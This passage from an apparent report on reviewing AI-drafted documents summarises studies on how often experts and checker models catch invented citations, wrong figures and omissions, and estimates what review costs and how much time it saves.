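Experts can miss invented details even when a model is writing about their own work. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists and engineers read a model's answers to questions about papers they had written. When they first commented freely, all ten noticed places where the model misinterpreted a paper, but only one noticed invented citation details, and only because the errors included that expert's own name. They then worked through a list of questions about specific types of error, and eight found invented citation details, according to the results table (the text names only five).

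Some of that gain may have come from reading the answers a second time. The study also used a small, old model, Mixtral 8x7B, so it shows what readers notice but doesn't measure how often current models invent citations. Even so, a list takes little effort to use, and a reviewer who checks whether each cited document exists and whether the citation gives the right author, date and page is less likely to miss a false one.

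### How much reviewers trust a draft

A run of good drafts can make a reviewer careless. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes a study of 27 radiologists who rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. A lawyer who has received ten accurate memos in a row is in a similar position, although reviewing a memo is not the same as rating an image.

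The closest evidence on documents is a study, summarised in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Review can work much better. *For the record*, a review of research on dictation and note-writing software, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. One possible reason is that a misheard word often leaves an odd sentence, whereas a language model's errors usually read well.

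Showing reviewers the model's reasoning doesn't seem to protect them from its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians often failed to improve their diagnosis, or made it worse, after seeing a biased answer from a model, and seeing its chain of reasoning did not reduce the effect. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports the effect named in its title even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, so most of the following remedies ask for output that is easy to check.

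### Confirm the files and list their contents

Before asking for analysis, the user should confirm that the model can read every file. Software can count the pages and tabs, and the user can compare the counts with the originals. Asking the model to quote the last sentence of each document often reveals a file that the system cut off.

The evidence for reviewing a document before it is used is indirect. In the OfficeQA Pro tests, converting scans into text raised accuracy by up to 20 points, though many errors remained. This result measures the benefit of making files readable but doesn't show whether checking them helps.

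Attachments need the same check. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI reviews of papers from Nature journals. The study records three cases where the AI missed supplementary material. One expert pointed out that the supposedly missing details were described at length in that material.

The user can ask the model to list every tab, comment, filter and embedded image in a workbook before it answers. Garre and colleagues propose this after examining four failed attempts on GDP.xlsx, and note that it takes only a few lines of Python. They did not test it, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The agents already had Python and still missed the evidence, which suggests that the user should request the list explicitly.

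A list also leaves some errors in place. It shows that a sheet contains a diagram, but not that the diagram labels the cabinet in question. Names can also mislead, as in one GDP.xlsx workbook where a tab name gives the wrong year.

### Require a quotation for each claim

A quotation gives the reviewer something specific to look up. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) compared three tools on questions about a supplied set of documents. Google's NotebookLM, which gives explicit citations, produced hallucinations in 13% of its answers, compared with 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini. The study had only 40 answers. The tools also differ in more than their citations, so the citations may account for only part of the gap.

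A model can also invent the quotation. *SEER* (2025) asked models to copy passages from a text and counted any passage that did not appear there, ignoring differences in punctuation and capitalization. For the worst of the small models, 16.3% of the copied passages were not in the text. When the models had to highlight passages within the text instead of copying them, the rate was 5% or less. Software can run the same comparison in seconds, so reviewers don't need to check by eye whether a quotation is real.

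Some products avoid the problem by building answers only from passages that software copies. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on questions about research papers. The software cannot invent wording, but it often selects the wrong words. Its best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 53.6 out of 100, compared with 48.7 for the best language model.

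Asking for more exact citations can make a model better at citing passages but worse at citing the right documents. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports one comparison in which a Qwen model's score for citing the exact passage rose from 6.2 to 24.2, while its score for citing the right documents fell from 58.1 to 49.3. For a contract, it is therefore worth requesting both the document and the passage, and checking them separately.

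After the software confirms that the words are in the file, a person still has to decide whether they support the claim and remain in force. The six-month notice period in the lease example would pass a text match because the original lease contains it.

### Calculate with code

Code adds up a column correctly every time and leaves a formula that a reviewer can inspect, but using code does not ensure that the column is the right one. A program written to apply the 3% increase to both years of the lease would return the same wrong total as the model did.

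Every agent in GDP.xlsx could run code and most attempts still failed, though the results don't show how many errors code prevented. In MBABench-2.0, most wrong answers came from misread instructions or poor judgment, which running code doesn't fix. A reviewer should therefore check the inputs, date range and units before looking at the result.

### Allow "not in the file" as an answer

A model is more likely to make up values when a form requires one for every field. In OpenAI's test with missing images, a looser format cut the rate at which GPT-5.2 answered despite the missing images by about 35 percentage points, to 54%.

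Permission to abstain also creates a different kind of error. The system that Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested was instructed to use only the supplied papers and to flag gaps, but it sometimes filled gaps from its training anyway. At other times it described something as not explicitly stated in a paper, such as the design of a microphone array, when the paper's whole purpose was to explain that design.

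If a model finds no trace of something in a document, the user can make that answer checkable by asking where the model looked. If the output is "I found no guarantee in the lease or the amendment," the reviewer knows that the schedules still need to be searched.

### Use a second model as a checker

A second model can find many errors cheaply. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to nine configurations of general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. GPT-5.5 caught the most errors, 71, at about $0.30 a paper, while the weakest tool caught 30.

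The systems did not all find the same errors. Together, the general-purpose models caught 91 errors, and adding the commercial tools raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so using a different model is more useful than running the same one again.

Litvak checked only some of the planted errors by hand and did not measure false alarms, so these figures need some caution. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and most did not match a planted error. Some of the unmatched comments may describe real flaws in the original papers, but someone has to read them all to find out. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports a similar test on astrophysics and machine learning papers. The strongest systems caught 57–73% of subtle errors, while the weakest caught less than 5% even when the errors were blatant.

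The user's instructions to the checker also matter. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed 40 short briefs with nine financial figures each. Twelve of the briefs contained a wrong figure. The model could look up each figure in the company's filing, but the instructions assigned a cost to every lookup.

| What the reviewer learned about the drafts | Wrong figures that got through |
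|---|---|
| The true error rate, 30% | 0 of 12 |
| A false error rate, 3% | 9 of 12 |
| The false rate, with a warning to treat it as unverified | 7 of 12 |

The misled reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 briefs. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the figure. The experiment covers one model and one kind of task, but it supports instructing the checker to check every figure and not telling it that the draft is reliable.

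### Search for omissions separately

In Litvak's test, all seven errors that no system caught were omissions. For one of them, he had deleted a paper's statement that the authors reported all their measures and exclusions.

When a draft leaves something out, a reviewer who starts from the draft has no sentence to check. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal drafting, argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do. This is slightly too strong, because an experienced reader may notice a gap. In the study of patient messages, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, but they missed most of both.

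Models are much worse at detecting omissions than other errors. Fox and colleagues made faulty copies of medical notes based on recorded consultations, removing, adding or altering one fact in each copy. They then tested eight ways of asking a model to judge the notes. The judges ranked the faulty note below the original 79–94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when one had been removed (counting each tie as half, so that chance is 50%).

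Rewording the question and taking several votes helped little. What worked better was to list the facts in the consultation first and then check whether each one was in the note:

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the judges that gave the whole note a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts, then check each in a separate step | 24.6% | 2.7% |
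| List and check within one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best method misses almost two-thirds of the faulty notes, so a clean result provides little assurance. If 30% of notes had an omission, about 22% of those that passed this check would still have one. Both listing methods failed when the note mentioned the missing fact under another heading. The thresholds also had to be reset before they worked on notes from commercial products.

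The same principle works for a person with a contract or a workbook. Suppose the client has asked for every right to end a lease early. The reviewer can search for omissions in five steps, before reading the draft:

1. Define the full set. Here it is every right of the landlord or the tenant to end the lease before its last day, as amended.
2. List every place where a member could be, including schedules, side letters, hidden rows, comments and pasted images.
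3. Search each place for different wordings, such as "break", "terminate" and "surrender", and read the sections where such rights usually appear.
4. Record the result for each place, even if there is nothing there.
5. Compare the finished list with the draft in both directions.

The order matters because a reviewer who has read the draft may look only for what it mentions. In the listing method with separate steps, the model that extracts the facts is not given the note. Step 2 would have led a reviewer to the three tenancies that Muse Spark missed, because they were on a separate tab.

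If two people search independently, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of items they find and $m$ the number that both find. The estimated size of the full set is

$$\hat{N}=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one person finds 12 rights, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. Together they have found 14, but the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, so about one is probably still missing. If both tend to overlook the same places, the estimate will be too low.

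### What remains after review

Suppose a memo has 200 claims and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the expected number of errors is two. A reviewer who catches 70% of them leaves 0.6 on average. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one remains is

$$1-(1-0.01\times0.3)^{200}\approx 45\%$$

A catch rate of 70% may be optimistic. At 30%, near the rate for the physicians who reviewed patient messages, 1.4 errors would remain on average, and the chance of at least one would be 75%. Neither figure includes omissions.

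The reviewer can do better in the same time by concentrating on the claims where an error would cost most. Suppose an error in any of 40 claims, such as notice periods and sums owed, would cost $20,000, while an error in any of the other 160 would cost $500. Lijo borrows a rule from the theory of searching for lost objects, in which each equal period of searching finds the same share of what is left. If spending the usual time on each claim leaves 30% of errors undetected, doubling that time leaves 30% of 30%, or 9%. To double the time on the 40 costly claims, the reviewer has to spend three-quarters of the usual time on each of the others, which leaves about 41% of their errors undetected.

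| | Equal time on every claim | Double time on the 40 costly claims |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught, costly claims | 70% | 91% |
| Share of errors caught, other claims | 70% | 59% |
| Average number of errors left | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Chance that at least one error remains | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that a costly error remains | 11% | 3.5% |
| Expected cost of remaining errors | $2,640 | $1,044 |

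The memo now contains slightly more errors, but their expected cost is 60% lower. The calculation assumes that more time always helps, but a reviewer who has misunderstood a clause may read it twice and still miss the error. A second reviewer may therefore be more useful than a second reading for the claims where an error would cost the most.

### What review costs

Review limits how much time a model can save, however fast it writes. If a task takes $H$ minutes by hand, and the assisted version takes $P$ minutes to specify, $L$ minutes of waiting and $V$ minutes to review, then

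$$\text{speedup}\le\frac{H}{P+L+V}$$

Lijo applies this to GDPval, where the work took an expert 404 minutes and grading took 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes, which brings the total with grading to 113.5 minutes and makes the work at most about 3.6 times faster. That assumes every draft is usable without further work. If the expert had to redo every draft that did not beat the human version (61% of them), the speedup would be only 1.12 times. OpenAI's announcement that models were roughly 100 times faster counted only the time the model took. Grading time is an imperfect substitute for review time, and GDPval did not measure the errors left after review.

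A quicker review saves time only if the errors it misses are cheap to fix. Lijo calculates a break-even cost per error:

$$\text{break-even cost}=\frac{\text{minutes saved per task}}{\text{extra errors per task}}$$

In one experiment, consultants without AI spent 37.7 minutes on a business problem, and 84.5% got it right. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it spent 26.2 minutes, but only 60% got it right. They saved 11.5 minutes but made 0.245 more errors per task, so using the model saves time overall only if correcting a wrong answer takes less than about 47 minutes. The researchers deliberately chose a problem that GPT-4 handled badly, so this figure does not apply to all consulting work.

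Review can also be wasteful when drafts are reliable. In another part of Lijo's experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 20 briefs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked every line and corrected nothing. Drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone and took 3.2 times as long.

But it takes a lot of checking to learn that a model is reliable enough to leave unchecked. In one of Lijo's examples, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it means losing ten hours. Checking is worthwhile in this case if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. A firm would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below that.

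The best data from everyday use come from clinicians who use AI drafts to answer patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In real use, clinicians almost always had to edit the drafts, and measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, which gave staff more to read.

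TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that the drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, which reviewing and editing might cancel out. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a larger analysis, of more than 146,000 conversations, which found that drafts often missed the clinical context and could add editing work. AI can save more time on longer documents, but they also take longer to check. In the simulations that *For the record* cites, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note.

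Users' impressions are a poor measure of whether a model saves time. In a 2025 study by the evaluation group METR, software developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points. A firm that wants to know should time the whole job, including review and later corrections, with and without the model.
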